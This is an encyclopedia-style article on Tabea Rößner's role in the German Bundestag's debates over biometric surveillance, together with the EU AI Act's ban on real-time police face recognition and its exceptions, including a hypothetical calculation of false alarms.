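# Tabea Rößner on biometric surveillance and prohibited practices in the EU AI Act

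## Rößner's office and the coalition's 2021 promise on biometric recognition

Tabea Rößner (born 1966) is a German journalist and politician of Alliance 90/The Greens. She joined the party in 1986, studied musicology, art history and media studies, and from 1991 worked freelance for broadcasters including ZDF and Hessischer Rundfunk. She co-chaired the Greens in Rhineland-Palatinate from 2001 to 2006 and sat in the Bundestag, the German federal parliament, from 2009 to 2025. There she worked first on culture and media, then on legal affairs and consumer protection. After the 2021 election she became chair of the Digital Affairs Committee, which led the Bundestag's work on the EU's AI Act.

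The AI Act sorts uses of AI by risk, and Article 5 lists the practices it prohibits. One of the most contested entries was remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance, without their active involvement, by comparing their face, gait or other bodily traits with a database. Rößner's party entered government in December 2021 with the Social Democrats (SPD) and the Free Democrats (FDP), forming what Germans call the traffic-light coalition after the parties' colours. The three parties had promised in writing that EU law should rule out biometric recognition in public spaces. Two years later the EU agreed on a law that allows police to use it in listed cases.

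### What a committee chair could do

The chair of a Bundestag committee convenes, prepares and runs its meetings. Under the German constitution, a committee can require any minister to appear before it, and the Bundestag can adopt an opinion on a draft EU law that the government must take into account when it negotiates. A chair also remains an ordinary member with a vote, so Rößner could speak for the Greens whenever the group put her forward. Her statements as chair are therefore weaker evidence of her own view than her speeches, and a Green policy paper is weaker still.

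At the committee's hearing on the AI Act on 26 September 2022, eight experts had about five minutes each for an opening statement, according to the Bundestag's verbatim record, *Wortprotokoll der 17. Sitzung* (2022). The parliamentary groups then took turns, largest first, with five minutes each for questions and answers together. In later rounds, the chair decides the order of speakers, within the rules of procedure. The record's cover lists Rößner as chair, but her deputy, Anna Kassautzki of the SPD, presided, and Rößner did not speak. Two other Greens asked the group's questions, neither of which was about biometrics.

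Rößner had no seat in the negotiations that produced the final text. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The national governments, meeting as the Council, agreed a common position on 6 December 2022, set out in the Rat der Europäischen Union's *Vorschlag für eine Verordnung des Europäischen Parlaments und des Rates* (2022). The European Parliament adopted its own position in June 2023. Next came the trilogue, the closed negotiations in which the three institutions settle the text of an EU law. The Parliament sends its lead negotiators and members from its political groups, including Greens/EFA, to which the German Greens' members belong. The government holding the Council's six-month presidency speaks for all 27 governments, and in the second half of 2023 that was Spain. Both the Parliament and the Council then have to approve the result.

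Germany could try to influence the presidency's negotiating mandate in the Council's preparatory meetings, but it had no veto, because such a law needs only the votes of 55 percent of the member states, representing 65 percent of the EU's population. As a committee chair in Berlin, Rößner could influence the mandate only indirectly, by pressing German ministers to press the presidency.

### From camera image to database match

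In remote biometric identification, software finds a face in an ordinary picture and turns and scales it to a standard position. A neural network converts the face into a template, a list of typically several hundred numbers. Developers train the network to produce similar lists for pictures of the same person and dissimilar lists for pictures of different people. The system compares the new template with those in a database and scores each pair for similarity. If a score passes a threshold the operator has chosen, the system reports a match, ideally for an officer to check. Lowering the threshold helps the police find more of the people they want but also leads them to stop more strangers.

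Biometric identification differs from related techniques because it uses a database. Face unlock on a phone compares one face with one stored template. Biometric categorisation does not require names. According to AlgorithmWatch (2023), for example, the Swiss railway company SBB wanted to show travellers advertising matched to their sex or age, but dropped that part of the tender after protests.

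Real-time identification compares people's biometric data as the cameras capture the images, or with no significant delay. The system creates a template, if only briefly, for everyone who walks past, and the police can stop a person who is still nearby. Frankfurt's police run such a system. The civil-rights organisation GFF took them to court over it in December 2025, and objects in *Large-scale AI-supported video surveillance in Frankfurt city center* that they analyse data on everyone in the cameras' field of view.

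Retrospective identification applies the same steps later to recorded material. It is called "retrograd" in German documents and "post" in the AI Act. The search can be narrow, as when an investigator takes one unknown face from a recording of a robbery and looks for it in a police database. But if an investigator searches a month of station footage for one known face, the search is sweeping, because the software has to process every passer-by on the recordings, much as a live system would.

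The boundary between the two is also unclear, since "significant delay" has no specified length. *Anonymität erhalten* (Domscheit-Berg, Sitte and colleagues, 2024), a motion by the Left party's members of the Bundestag, objected that police could film a demonstration, search the footage very shortly afterwards and call the search retrospective.

False alarms are easiest to see with numbers, all of them hypothetical here. Suppose 100,000 people pass the cameras of a busy station in a day, the police watchlist holds 1,000 templates, and the system wrongly matches two different people once in a million comparisons. Each passer-by goes through 1,000 comparisons, so the chance of at least one false match is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000, or almost exactly 0.1 percent. That makes about 100 false alarms a day. If ten people on the list really do pass and the system picks out eight of them, officers receive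 108 alarms, of which eight are right: roughly one in fourteen. The system has correctly ignored 99.9 percent of the innocent, and still most alarms are wrong, because nearly everyone in a station is innocent. With 10,000 templates on the list and the same error rate per comparison, the false alarms rise to nearly 1,000 a day. (The sum treats comparisons as independent, which is generous. A commuter who resembles someone on the list may set off the alarm every morning.)

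Retrospective searches, by contrast, can falsely match people who were never near the station. An investigator who compares one face with five million stored templates should expect about five false matches at the same error rate.

### The motion of January 2020

Before the coalition formed, Germany's Federal Police tested face recognition at Berlin's Südkreuz station from August 2017 to July 2018, according to the questioners' preamble in the Bundesregierung's *Ergebnisse des Pilotprojekts zur biometrischen Gesichtserkennung am Bahnhof Berlin Südkreuz* (2018). A plan followed to install live recognition at 135 railway stations and 14 airports, according to Biometric Update's *Draft bill allowing German police to search web with facial recognition panned*. Horst Seehofer, then interior minister, removed the clause needed for this from his draft police law on 24 January 2020, but his spokesman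 insisted that the idea had not been abandoned.

A few days later, Rößner signed the Greens' response, the motion *Freiheit und Rechtsstaatlichkeit erhalten*, on which hers is the third of seventeen individual names. In it, von Notz, Mihalic and colleagues (2020) called on the government to abandon police face recognition in publicly accessible spaces. They wanted a German statute against identifying people there without specific cause ("anlasslos"), a matching ban at EU level, and an independent study of the effects on fundamental rights. Their main worry was that any camera could be upgraded until everybody was permanently identifiable in real time, and that people who feel watched change how they behave. They also argued that the systems did not work well enough. They predicted thousands of wrongly stored records a day, based on the Südkreuz results and the criticism of them by the hackers'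 association Chaos Computer Club. That order of magnitude is plausible. At the hypothetical rate used above, 135 stations with an average of 20,000 passers-by would yield 2,700 false alarms a day.

The motion is less clear about retrospective identification than its title suggests. The signatories granted that video recordings can, under certain conditions, help to identify and convict offenders afterwards, but they were writing about recordings in general and did not endorse matching them by software. The statute they asked for was aimed at identification without specific cause, so it might not cover a search for a suspect after a robbery. They also demanded that the government drop its plans for police face recognition, and they did not limit that demand to identification without cause.

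This group text is evidence that Rößner was willing to support these demands, but it does not show who drafted them or how she would have ranked them. Her part in the coalition talks of autumn 2021 does not provide a statement of her own either, because she sat in the working group on culture and media, while the promises on biometrics are in the agreement's sections on digital technology and security.

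The motion helps explain why three rather different parties could agree on the point. The index to the Bundestag's record also lists an FDP motion in the same plenary debate, with a title that claimed a right to anonymity in public space. That same month, Saskia Esken, then co-leader of the SPD, had recommended considering a Europe-wide ban, as von Notz and colleagues noted with approval.

### Two passages, and what they leave open

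The parties set out their programme in the *Koalitionsvertrag 2021–2025*, a coalition agreement that was politically but not legally binding. In the paragraph supporting the AI Act, they wrote that "biometrische Erkennung im öffentlichen Raum" (biometric recognition in public spaces) and automated state scoring of citizens were "europarechtlich auszuschließen" (to be ruled out under EU law). In the section on freedom and security, they accepted video surveillance at crime hotspots as a supplement to policing, but rejected blanket video surveillance and "den Einsatz von biometrischer Erfassung zu Überwachungszwecken" (the use of biometric recording for surveillance purposes). They also promised a right to anonymity in public spaces and on the internet.

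Neither passage mentions real-time or retrospective use, but the wording suggests that the promise covers both. The Commission's draft, published seven months earlier, limited its ban on biometric identification to real-time use for law enforcement, with exceptions. The coalition's negotiators could have copied that limit, but they wrote "recognition" without a qualifier. Retrospective use also undermines anonymity in public, because the police can still name a person from a recording a week later.

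The narrower reading has some support, though. In a retrospective search, the camera is in a public space but the recognition happens in a police office, so "recognition in public spaces" can be read as describing live systems. "Surveillance purposes" may not include investigating a particular crime. The parties had also just accepted cameras at crime hotspots, presumably expecting someone to review the recordings. The broad reading seems better, but a ministry that preferred the narrow one could adopt it without distorting the text much.

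The word "recognition" can also be read too broadly. Taken literally, it would cover a passenger unlocking her phone on a tram, which nobody meant to forbid, so it needs a limit that the text doesn't provide. The draft AI Act supplied one with the word "remote". At the 2022 hearing, Anke Domscheit-Berg of the Left questioned Angela Müller of the advocacy organisation AlgorithmWatch about the draft. Domscheit-Berg asked how far away "remote" was, and whether the law would protect her from a man sitting opposite on the underground who wanted to identify her face. She also asked whether the draft covered what the coalition had promised.

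Müller doubted that the draft ban would fulfil the coalition's promise. She told the Bundestag committee that it covered only law enforcement, leaving schools, transport operators and private companies free to identify people. It also covered only real-time systems, and she saw no reason why identifying demonstrators in stored video should infringe fundamental rights any less. She added that the exceptions were wide and that governments in the Council wanted to exempt national security altogether. If all this passed, she warned, the government would be treating its promise as kept while questions remained open. Maximilian Funke-Kaiser of the FDP, a coalition party, had told the same hearing that everyone agreed face recognition belonged on the list of banned technologies, but he did not say which kind.

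Observers had read the promise differently from the start. The digital-rights network EDRi, in *New German government calls for European ban on biometric mass surveillance* (2021), took it as echoing its own campaign for a Europe-wide ban and as the strongest commitment yet from a European government. The trade publication Biometric Update, in *Incoming German gov backs EU ban on AI public facial recognition*, took it as support for the Commission's proposal. These interpretations differ greatly because the Commission's proposal already contained the exceptions that campaigners wanted to remove.

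The other weak point is the word "europarechtlich" ("under European law"). It committed the coalition to seek a result that one government among 27 could not deliver alone, with no fallback if the others refused. The passage on surveillance purposes names no forum, so it can be read as requiring national legislation. Seventeen organisations read it that way in Humanistische Union's *Offener Brief* (2024), after the European route had failed. In November 2022, while that route was still open, AlgorithmWatch's *Biometrische Überwachung im öffentlich zugänglichen Raum* (2022), a joint statement by 24 organisations, asked ministers to keep their word in the Council. Basic Thinking's *Biometrische Überwachung* (2023) reported that by January 2023 the government was ruling out real-time identification but keeping retrospective identification available, and called this a breach of the agreement.

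## October and November 2023: Rößner and the Greens during the trilogues

By October 2023, the trilogue on the AI Act had been running for four months, and the negotiators had still not agreed how far to restrict biometric identification. The Commission's 2021 draft banned police from using real-time identification in publicly accessible spaces, except to search for victims of crime, including missing children, to avert an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to find people suspected of serious offences. Greens/EFA criticised these exceptions. The draft allowed retrospective identification as a "high-risk" use, subject to requirements such as documentation and human oversight.

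The European Parliament adopted a stricter text on 14 June 2023, by 499 votes to 28 with 93 abstentions. The vote was on its position as a whole, so the figures do not measure support for the biometric clauses. Parliament deleted the exceptions for real-time identification and extended the ban from the police to everyone, including private companies. It was more lenient on retrospective identification. The police could still analyse recorded footage of public spaces with court authorisation, as part of a targeted search connected with a specific serious crime that had already happened.

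The governments in the Council wanted wider police powers than the Commission had proposed. Their common position of December 2022 dropped the requirement that a threat be imminent and added threats to critical infrastructure. The Bundesregierung (2023), Germany's federal government, described some less conspicuous parts of the Council's text in an answer to members of the Left party. Public authorities would have to register in an EU database before using a high-risk system, but police, border and asylum authorities would not. The Council also wanted to waive the rule that two people must separately check a match before anyone acts on it, wherever EU or national law treats that rule as disproportionate. The double check matters because even a fairly accurate system can produce mostly false alarms in a busy station.

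The Council adopted this position unanimously, so Germany voted for it too.

### The Left's question and the government's answer

Germany attached a statement to its vote, listing improvements it still wanted. On biometrics, it wanted the EU to ban real-time identification but not retrospective identification.

In July 2023 Sitte, Gohlke and other members of the Left (2023) submitted *Die Positionen der Bundesregierung in der weiteren Verhandlung zur KI-Verordnung*, a Kleine Anfrage, which is a list of written questions that the government answers in writing. In the eighth of 34 questions, they asked how the government justified supporting retrospective identification, and with it a departure from the coalition agreement. They also asked why the government thought such searches constitutional, and whether they did not require the police to collect and store biometric data first.

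The economics ministry, headed by the Green politician Robert Habeck, replied in late August. The German government denied departing from the coalition agreement, on the grounds that the agreement rejected biometric recording "for surveillance purposes". It said Germany had merely asked that EU law not rule out retrospective identification, for example when investigators evaluate evidence. Any use by the German state would still need a legal basis that complied with the constitution.

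This defence relies on the agreement's passage on surveillance and omits the paragraph on the AI Act, whose promise has no such limit. Asking for EU law *not* to rule out a form of biometric recognition seems to be the opposite of what the parties promised there. The government could have argued that the promise covered only live systems, but it did not. Its better point is that an EU law without a ban would not oblige Germany to use the technology, and the Bundestag could still forbid it.

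The government also evaded a question about real-time identification. The Left's members asked whether it supported the Council's clause letting member states decide on real-time use themselves. The government referred them to its introductory remarks, which do not mention biometrics.

### Rößner's speech of 13 October

The Bundestag debated the negotiations on 13 October 2023, on motions by the CDU/CSU, the conservative opposition, and the far-right AfD. Rößner spoke fourth, for the Greens. According to the Bundestag's *Stenografischer Bericht 129. Sitzung* (2023), she began by mocking the CDU/CSU for worrying so late that Germany might fall behind. From what Sleeping Beauty slumber had they woken, she asked, when developers had been training foundation models for over ten years? (Foundation models are large general-purpose models on which developers build products such as ChatGPT.)

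She then made an economic case for regulation. To be competitive, she said, Europe needed laboratories, research money, better conditions for founders and access to data, but also a legal framework that companies could rely on. Many companies were asking for one, she said, and even big technology firms were warning of AI's risks, so calls for deregulation were "anachronistic". Common standards would make competition fair. Because the AI Act sorts uses by risk, she argued, it would also cover technologies that did not exist yet, and lawmakers would no longer have to catch up with each new development.

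Rößner accused the CDU/CSU of wanting to delete the fundamental rights impact assessment, and the AfD of wanting to drop the high-risk category altogether. To illustrate the risks, she cited the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which, she said, AI had led to false fraud accusations against tens of thousands of families and driven some people to suicide. She also mentioned automated dismissals in the United States, chatbots that reinforced suicidal tendencies, and credit scores that favoured men over women. She then listed areas where organisations already used AI, including research and banking and ending with police work. She argued that this made it all the more important to protect data, consumers and fundamental rights.

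The longest part of the speech was about generative AI. She said creative workers were demanding payment for companies' use of their work as training data, and she warned that the models would run out of new material if nobody could earn a living by creating it. She also feared for democracy, since many people already had trouble telling journalism from advertising or false reports. She therefore welcomed the European Parliament's decision to include generative AI in the law. She then criticised the CDU/CSU for wanting to remove environmental requirements and ended by predicting that many other countries would follow the EU's example.

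She did not mention biometric identification in the speech or name any practice that the AI Act should prohibit. Her reference to police work came closest, but it contained no demand specific to the police. This may be because she was answering the CDU/CSU's motion, which did not deal with the subject either. The speech still gives some indication of her emphasis that day, since she discussed ChatGPT's electricity consumption, which she compared with that of the city of Oldenburg, but not face recognition.

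Later in the debate, Thomas Jarzombek of the CDU/CSU complained that Rößner, the chair of the Digital Affairs Committee, had spent five minutes listing only risks. She called out, "Das stimmt nicht!" (that's not true).

### Who did raise biometrics that day

Two of the fifteen speakers talked about biometric surveillance, while most of the others argued over generative AI and competitiveness. Ronja Kemmer opened for the CDU/CSU with the convenience of unlocking a phone with one's face, then asked for rules that left companies enough freedom. Parsa Marvi of the SPD was close to Rößner on copyright and the environment, and also wanted binding rules. Sitte warned that the draft left technology companies loopholes for restricting fundamental rights, and complained that the government's answers to the Left's questions had left its position unclear. She did not mention the answer on retrospective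 identification.

The AfD's first speaker, Barbara Benkstein, warned of an overcomplicated legal framework. Her colleague Eugen Schmidt declared that real-time biometric surveillance must not become reality in Germany. But the party seems to have made a large exception for migrants. In the same speech, Schmidt demanded every technical means for border protection and for what he called the "remigration" of migrants. The AfD's motion also asked that the AI Act not prohibit AI for border protection or for checking travel documents, according to the Bundestag's summary in *Debatte über die Europäische KI-Verordnung* (2023).

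The other was Tobias Bacherle, who spoke last, for the Greens. He told the CDU/CSU that they had forgotten a point that was still open. He said the Greens had wanted to rule out real-time scans completely, "und nicht nur die Echtzeit-Scans" (and not only the real-time scans). The European Parliament's position excluded real-time identification. He now asked for clear conditions on retrospective identification: a court order, a restriction to serious crimes, a basis in statute, and separate systems. He did not explain the last condition, but it would presumably stop the police from running live searches on equipment bought to search recordings.

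Bacherle's conditions are close to what the European Parliament had adopted and retreat from the broad reading of the coalition's promise. He was at least open about this, unlike the government in August. His speech shows what the Greens were prepared to accept by then, and it may mean that the group had divided the topics between its two speakers. It does not show whether Rößner agreed with him. She called out "Genau!" (exactly) when he told the CDU/CSU that they could read the German position in the statement attached to the Council vote. That statement includes the government's line on retrospective identification, but Bacherle had not yet discussed biometrics, and both were rebutting the charge that nobody knew what Germany wanted.

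### 8 November: "we rightly want to ban"

Rößner did take up the subject four weeks later, on 8 November, when the Digital Affairs Committee discussed a motion by the Left on the AI Act. Her deputy Kassautzki presided, so she spoke as an ordinary member for the Greens. Some uses of AI, she said, such as face recognition in public spaces or emotion recognition, "wollen wir zu Recht verbieten" (we rightly want to ban), according to the Bundestag's *Protokollauszug der 48. Sitzung* (2023). She added that there was broad agreement on this.

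Rößner directly supports a ban here in her own words, but only in a sentence or two of a speech otherwise about legal certainty, digital skills, labelling and foundation models. She had introduced her remarks as the Greens' position, so "we" most naturally means her group, though it could also include the coalition. Like the coalition agreement, her statement did not limit the ban to real-time identification. Taken literally, "face recognition in public spaces" also covers searches of recorded footage. But Bacherle had accepted such searches under conditions in October, and Rößner, who had three minutes to speak, may have been using shorthand for whatever ban the group then supported.

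Rößner spoke only briefly about emotion recognition. Kemmer, who spoke just before her, had defended a project in southern Germany that used the technology with autistic children. The European Parliament's ban would not have applied to medical uses, since it covered policing, borders, workplaces and education. Rößner did not say whether she wanted a broader ban.

Sitte opened the discussion by attacking retrospective face recognition as a back door to blanket surveillance, contrary to the coalition agreement. She asked the government to answer yes or no whether it supported such searches and whether it considered the criticism from nearly thirty civil-society organisations baseless. The questions were not addressed to Rößner, but they gave her an obvious opportunity to be precise about recordings, and she did not respond to them.

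Anna Christmann, another Green and the economics ministry's commissioner for the digital economy and start-ups, replied at the end of the session. She said it remained clear that real-time remote biometric identification in public spaces was "europarechtlich auszuschließen" (to be ruled out under European law). That phrase comes from the coalition agreement, which does not contain the words "in real time". She said the government took "a more differentiated view" of retrospective identification and was still coordinating its position. She also said that Germany was closer to the European Parliament than other member states were on some points, such as a ban on biometric categorisation systems that discriminate against consumers or intimidate them.

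All groups except the Left then recommended that the Bundestag reject the motion. According to Rößner, the Greens objected mainly because the Left wanted to classify all foundation models as high-risk. The vote is therefore weak evidence of the Greens' views on biometrics.

### 15 November: where "retrospective" begins

A week later the committee discussed the CDU/CSU's motion, and this time Rößner both chaired the session and spoke first for the Greens. She said the Greens would reject the motion because it was inconsistent, calling for uniform enforcement but opposing an EU authority, and because it ignored important matters, including "biometric mass surveillance" and sustainability. The Bundestag's *Wortprotokoll der 49. Sitzung* (2023) shows that she then questioned the government about international AI bodies and open-source software.

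The complaint was fair, though it applied equally to her own October speech on the same motion. "Biometric mass surveillance" is also looser than the term she had used a week earlier. Campaigners apply it to recorded footage as well, whereas the government used it to mean live systems.

Anke Domscheit-Berg of the Left then pressed the government on the boundary between real-time and retrospective identification, asking whether, if real time meant now, half a minute later was already retrospective. Malte Büttner, a head of unit at the justice ministry, answered that real-time identification ended when the recording was complete, and that a recording was not complete after every single frame. He thought the difference in what the state was doing mattered more, because live systems identified huge numbers of people, while investigators working with a recording had a concrete question about a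 particular person.

Armand Zorn of the SPD, a coalition party, said this exchange had made him suspicious, and asked how the law could draw a clear line between the two. Christmann replied that the essential difference was whether the police had a specific cause. Zorn then asked whether they would also need a court order, and whether the two kinds of system would be technically separate. These were two of the four conditions Bacherle had named in October. Büttner addressed neither in his reply, so Zorn repeated the question, and Christmann assured him only that the government wanted a clear distinction.

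The government treated live searches and searches without a specific cause as the same thing. It justified a ban on live searches by the absence of a specific cause, but the ban would also cover a live search for one known kidnapper, which has such a cause. Domscheit-Berg described the reverse case, in which cameras record every demonstration and market square, and the next day a police officer runs a whole database of wanted offenders against the footage. This search is retrospective and has a cause, because each offender is a specific target, but the software still has to examine everyone who was there. She expected this to lead to more cameras and more storage, and expected people to change their behaviour because of it.

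Büttner conceded that the AI Act could not fully prevent her scenario, partly because it does not regulate video surveillance. He said Germany would use its own law to require a court order for retrospective searches, depending on how severe the intrusion was. In Brussels, he said, the aim was to stop live identification, which was "hard enough". This is the most persuasive part of the government's case. Most other governments wanted the police exceptions, and demanding a complete ban might have weakened Germany's influence on real-time use. But making this argument meant admitting that the coalition was pursuing less than it had promised, which the government had denied in August.

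Rößner did not comment on any of this. She interrupted Domscheit-Berg in the first round and moved on after Zorn's last question, both times because the session was running late. Domscheit-Berg resumed in the second round. This was ordinary chairing and does not indicate Rößner's opinion. The Greens' second turn went to Bacherle, who asked about international summits. Across both committee sessions and her October speech, Rößner did not address retrospective identification or the Left's charge that the government had departed from the coalition agreement.

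The committee recommended rejecting the CDU/CSU's motion. Rößner signed the committee's report as chair and as one of six rapporteurs. The Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Digitales* (2023) presents her point about biometric mass surveillance as the Greens' position and does not mention the argument over retrospective identification.

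## December 2023: the police exceptions and Rößner's response

The last trilogue meeting, from 6 to 8 December 2023, ended with a deal. The European Parliament had wanted to ban real-time identification without exceptions, while most governments wanted wide powers for their police. The negotiators agreed on a ban that each member state can partly lift by passing its own law. The Bundestag's Digital Affairs Committee discussed the result five days later, before its members had the full text.

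### The prohibited practices

Article 5 of the European Parliament and Council's *Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (2024) contains eight prohibited practices. Seven of them bind the companies that sell an AI system as well as those who use it. They cover systems that:

- manipulate people with subliminal or deceptive techniques into decisions likely to cause significant harm
- exploit people's age, disability or social or economic situation in a similarly harmful way
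- score people by their behaviour or personality, if this leads to disproportionate treatment or to disadvantages in an unrelated area of life
- predict from profiling or personality traits alone whether someone will commit a crime
- build face recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting pictures from the internet or surveillance cameras
- infer emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons
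- use biometric data to infer a person's race, political opinions, trade union membership, beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation.

The eighth prohibited practice is real-time identification in publicly accessible spaces for law enforcement. The Act prohibits only using such systems for this purpose, so companies may still sell them. The prohibitions have applied since 2 February 2025, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu, an online edition of the law.

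The EU added "nudification" apps to the AI Act's prohibited practices in 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital-Omnibus-Verordnung zur KI* (2026) bars providers from selling AI systems intended to produce realistic intimate material of identifiable people without their consent, or depictions of child sexual abuse. It also bars them from selling general image generators if users can foreseeably and repeatedly obtain such material and the provider has not taken reasonable precautions. The ban took effect in December 2026, as the European Commission announced in *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026).

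The Act only partly prohibits face recognition in public spaces and emotion recognition, the two uses Rößner had wanted to ban in November 2023. Police and border authorities may still use emotion recognition, although the European Parliament had wanted to stop them. The eighth prohibition does not cover private companies or schools that identify people in public, though data protection law still restricts them. The Act also exempts AI used exclusively for national security. In 2022, Angela Müller of AlgorithmWatch warned the Bundestag committee about most of these gaps.

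### Live searches

The police may use real-time identification only where it is strictly necessary for one of three purposes:

- to search for specific victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation, or for missing persons
- to avert a specific, substantial and imminent threat to life or physical safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack, which may be present or merely foreseeable
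- to locate or identify someone suspected of a listed crime.

The governments had wanted to drop the word "imminent" and add threats to critical infrastructure. They got neither change, although the list of crimes includes sabotage.

That list has sixteen entries, according to the European Commission's *Annex II*. They include terrorism, murder, rape, kidnapping, drug and arms trafficking, environmental crime, and membership of a criminal organisation involved in any of the other listed offences. Robbery counts only if it is organised or armed, and ordinary theft and fraud are not on the list. The offence must also carry a maximum sentence of at least four years in the country concerned. Because this threshold depends on the maximum sentence, it can cover minor cases. Where drug trafficking carries anything from a fine to five years in prison, a small dealer's offence meets both conditions.

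The police may use the technology only if their country has passed a law specifying the purposes and offences for which it is allowed. The police force must then assess the effects on fundamental rights and register the system in an EU database. For each use, it also needs prior authorisation from a court or an independent administrative authority whose decisions are binding. That body must examine the evidence and limit the search to the time, place and people strictly necessary.

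The police may use the system only "to confirm the identity of the specifically targeted individual". This seems to rule out a permanent watchlist of everyone they want to find. They must also report each use to the data protection authority and to the market surveillance authority, the body that enforces the AI Act. No one may make a decision that has adverse legal effects on a person solely because the system reported a match.

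In an emergency, the police can start a search without authorisation or registration if they apply for authorisation within 24 hours. If the court refuses, they must stop immediately and delete the data and results. But Article 5 sets no deadline for the court to decide, so a slow court could leave an unlawful search running.

### Recorded footage

The Act defines retrospective identification as all remote biometric identification that is not real-time. Real-time identification includes "limited short delays", so that the police cannot evade the rules by waiting briefly. Footage half a minute old, which Anke Domscheit-Berg asked about in November, presumably still counts as real-time, but the Act does not specify when a delay stops being short.

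The Act treats retrospective identification as a high-risk use, not a prohibited practice, and Article 26(10) sets the main limits on its use by police. According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, the police need authorisation to search for a particular person suspected or convicted of a crime, but they can apply up to 48 hours late. This applies to any criminal offence, with no list of qualifying offences and no minimum sentence. The police need no authorisation to identify a potential suspect for the first time if they rely on "objective and verifiable facts directly linked to the offence". Article 26 does not require a new national law, though data protection law requires a legal basis for processing biometric data.

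The article rules out untargeted searches that have no link to a crime, a criminal proceeding, a genuine threat of a crime or a specific missing person. It is less clear about the case Domscheit-Berg had described, in which an officer runs a whole database of wanted offenders against footage of a demonstration. That search may not be "untargeted", because each offender provides a link to a crime. However, each use must also be limited to what is strictly necessary for investigating "a specific criminal offence", and a search for thousands of people wanted for different offences hardly fits that limit. A court would probably stop it, but the text could have excluded it more plainly.

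These rules also start later because they are among the duties for high-risk systems. The 2026 amendment postponed those duties to December 2027 at the earliest, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Until then, the AI Act restricts the police's live searches but not their searches of recordings, which only national and data protection law govern.

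### One suspect, two searches

Suppose the police suspect a man of armed robbery, have his photograph and expect him at a busy station. Their country has passed the necessary law, and the crime carries well over four years in prison. They apply to a judge, who allows them to search only for his face, only at that station, for three days. If they instead learn at noon that he is already on his way, they can switch on the facial recognition system at once and apply by noon the next day. If the system reports a match, the police need further confirmation before they can arrest him, such as an officer's own comparison or the suspect's identity papers.

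Restricting the search to one person would cut false alarms in the earlier calculation from about 100 a day to one every ten days, but the system would still have to scan everyone who walks past.

Suppose instead that he passed through yesterday, and the police run the same photograph against the station's recordings. The software again examines everyone, but the police can wait up to 48 hours before applying for authorisation, and they do not need to suspect him of a serious crime. If he had stolen a bicycle, a live search for him would be illegal, but searching yesterday's footage could be lawful if national law permitted it and the authorising body considered it strictly necessary.

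Finally, suppose nobody knows who the robber is, and the police have only his face from a security camera. They need no authorisation under the AI Act to compare it with five million stored photographs, because they are identifying a suspect for the first time. There is a practical case for this exception, since such a search is often the first step in an investigation and the camera has recorded the crime. But this search would produce about five false matches by the earlier estimate, far more than either of the others, so the Act omits the outside check where innocent people are most likely to come under suspicion.

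### 13 December: a committee without the text

Rößner chaired the committee's session on 13 December and also spoke for the Greens. Two ministries reported on the deal. According to the Bundestag's *Protokollauszug der 54. Sitzung* (2023), Franziska Brantner, a Green and parliamentary state secretary at the economics ministry, stressed that everything she said was provisional. The government had received only parts of the agreement in writing and knew the rest from oral reports. It expected the full text around Christmas.

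Klaus Meyer-Cabri, a head of department at the justice ministry, restated Germany's position that real-time biometric identification should be banned without exceptions. He said there had been no majority in the Council for such a strict ban, so the deal banned it in principle, with a few exceptions. He named the safeguards he knew of, including a court order, the restriction to a specific person and repeated proportionality tests. In his view, these came very close to Germany's position.

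They make a live search much narrower than the mass surveillance that critics feared. But "close" understates one difference: a complete ban gives the police no reason to connect station cameras to face recognition software, whereas under the deal, a country that wants to find a kidnapped child within minutes needs the equipment in place beforehand. Thomas Jarzombek of the CDU/CSU made this point, complaining that the deal would create "an infrastructure". The Greens' motion that Rößner signed in January 2020 made a similar argument.

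Jarzombek called the result the "worst of both worlds", because it allowed biometric identification and also burdened foundation models with bureaucracy. He asked whether the government would apply only the EU minimum or use its freedom to be stricter. After the officials answered his other questions, Rößner, as chair, pointed out that they had not answered this one. They returned to copyright, and she did not insist.

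Rößner spoke next, for the Greens. She said they were looking forward to the final text but fundamentally disagreed with Jarzombek. They thought it was right to conclude the trilogue, above all because the deal created rules and legal certainty. She then asked how the government would organise supervision. Germany's federal structure had already made it hard to implement the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, and the country had about 200 product safety authorities. She also asked who would decide on the technical standards, and when. Brantner answered that standards organisations would draft them by consensus among companies, consumers and other groups.

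Rößner neither defended nor criticised the police exceptions. Her disagreement with Jarzombek does not mean she approved of them, since he had attacked two parts of the deal and she replied by judging it as a whole. Her question about supervision is somewhat relevant to biometrics, because market surveillance authorities receive the reports on live searches, but she was asking about product safety. Her emphasis was much the same as in her October speech.

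Maximilian Mordhorst of the FDP said he was pleased to hear such a clear statement against biometric surveillance from the CDU/CSU, apparently for the first time. He asked the officials whether countries that cared less about civil rights could exploit loopholes, which would also affect Germans travelling there. Brantner wanted to see the text first. Meyer-Cabri, who said he was relying on what the ministry had heard, replied that the negotiators had secured a court order requirement for retrospective identification, which he called a very important bolt against loopholes. The final text was weaker, since an administrative authority can authorise such identification and a first identification needs no authorisation.

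Tobias Bacherle, who took the Greens' second turn, asked about the next steps, then said it was "besorgniserregend" (worrying) that the negotiators had had to discuss biometric surveillance at all. He praised Germany for standing up for civil rights and asked where the strongest resistance had come from. Meyer-Cabri answered that most countries had taken a different position, including France, which had been very concerned about doing without the technology at the Olympic Games.

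Bacherle's comment was the clearest criticism from the Greens that day, but he did not address whether the deal met the four conditions he had set for retrospective identification in October. The final text mostly does not meet them. It requires a court order only in some cases, and in those cases an administrative authority can give approval instead of a court. It does not restrict searches to serious crimes or require separate systems for live and recorded images. Only his demand for a statutory basis is met, and that requirement comes from data protection law.

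Rößner came closest to addressing the subject in a remark from the chair. Maximilian Funke-Kaiser of the FDP had asked whether a German ban would fall to the federal government or the states, and Meyer-Cabri had replied only that criminal procedure was federal law and police law was state law. "Wir sehen, das ist alles schwierig" (we see, this is all difficult), Rößner said, before explaining that she had restarted the clock for him. At the end, she thanked the officials and said the real task of putting the law into practice was only beginning.

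### Reactions outside the committee

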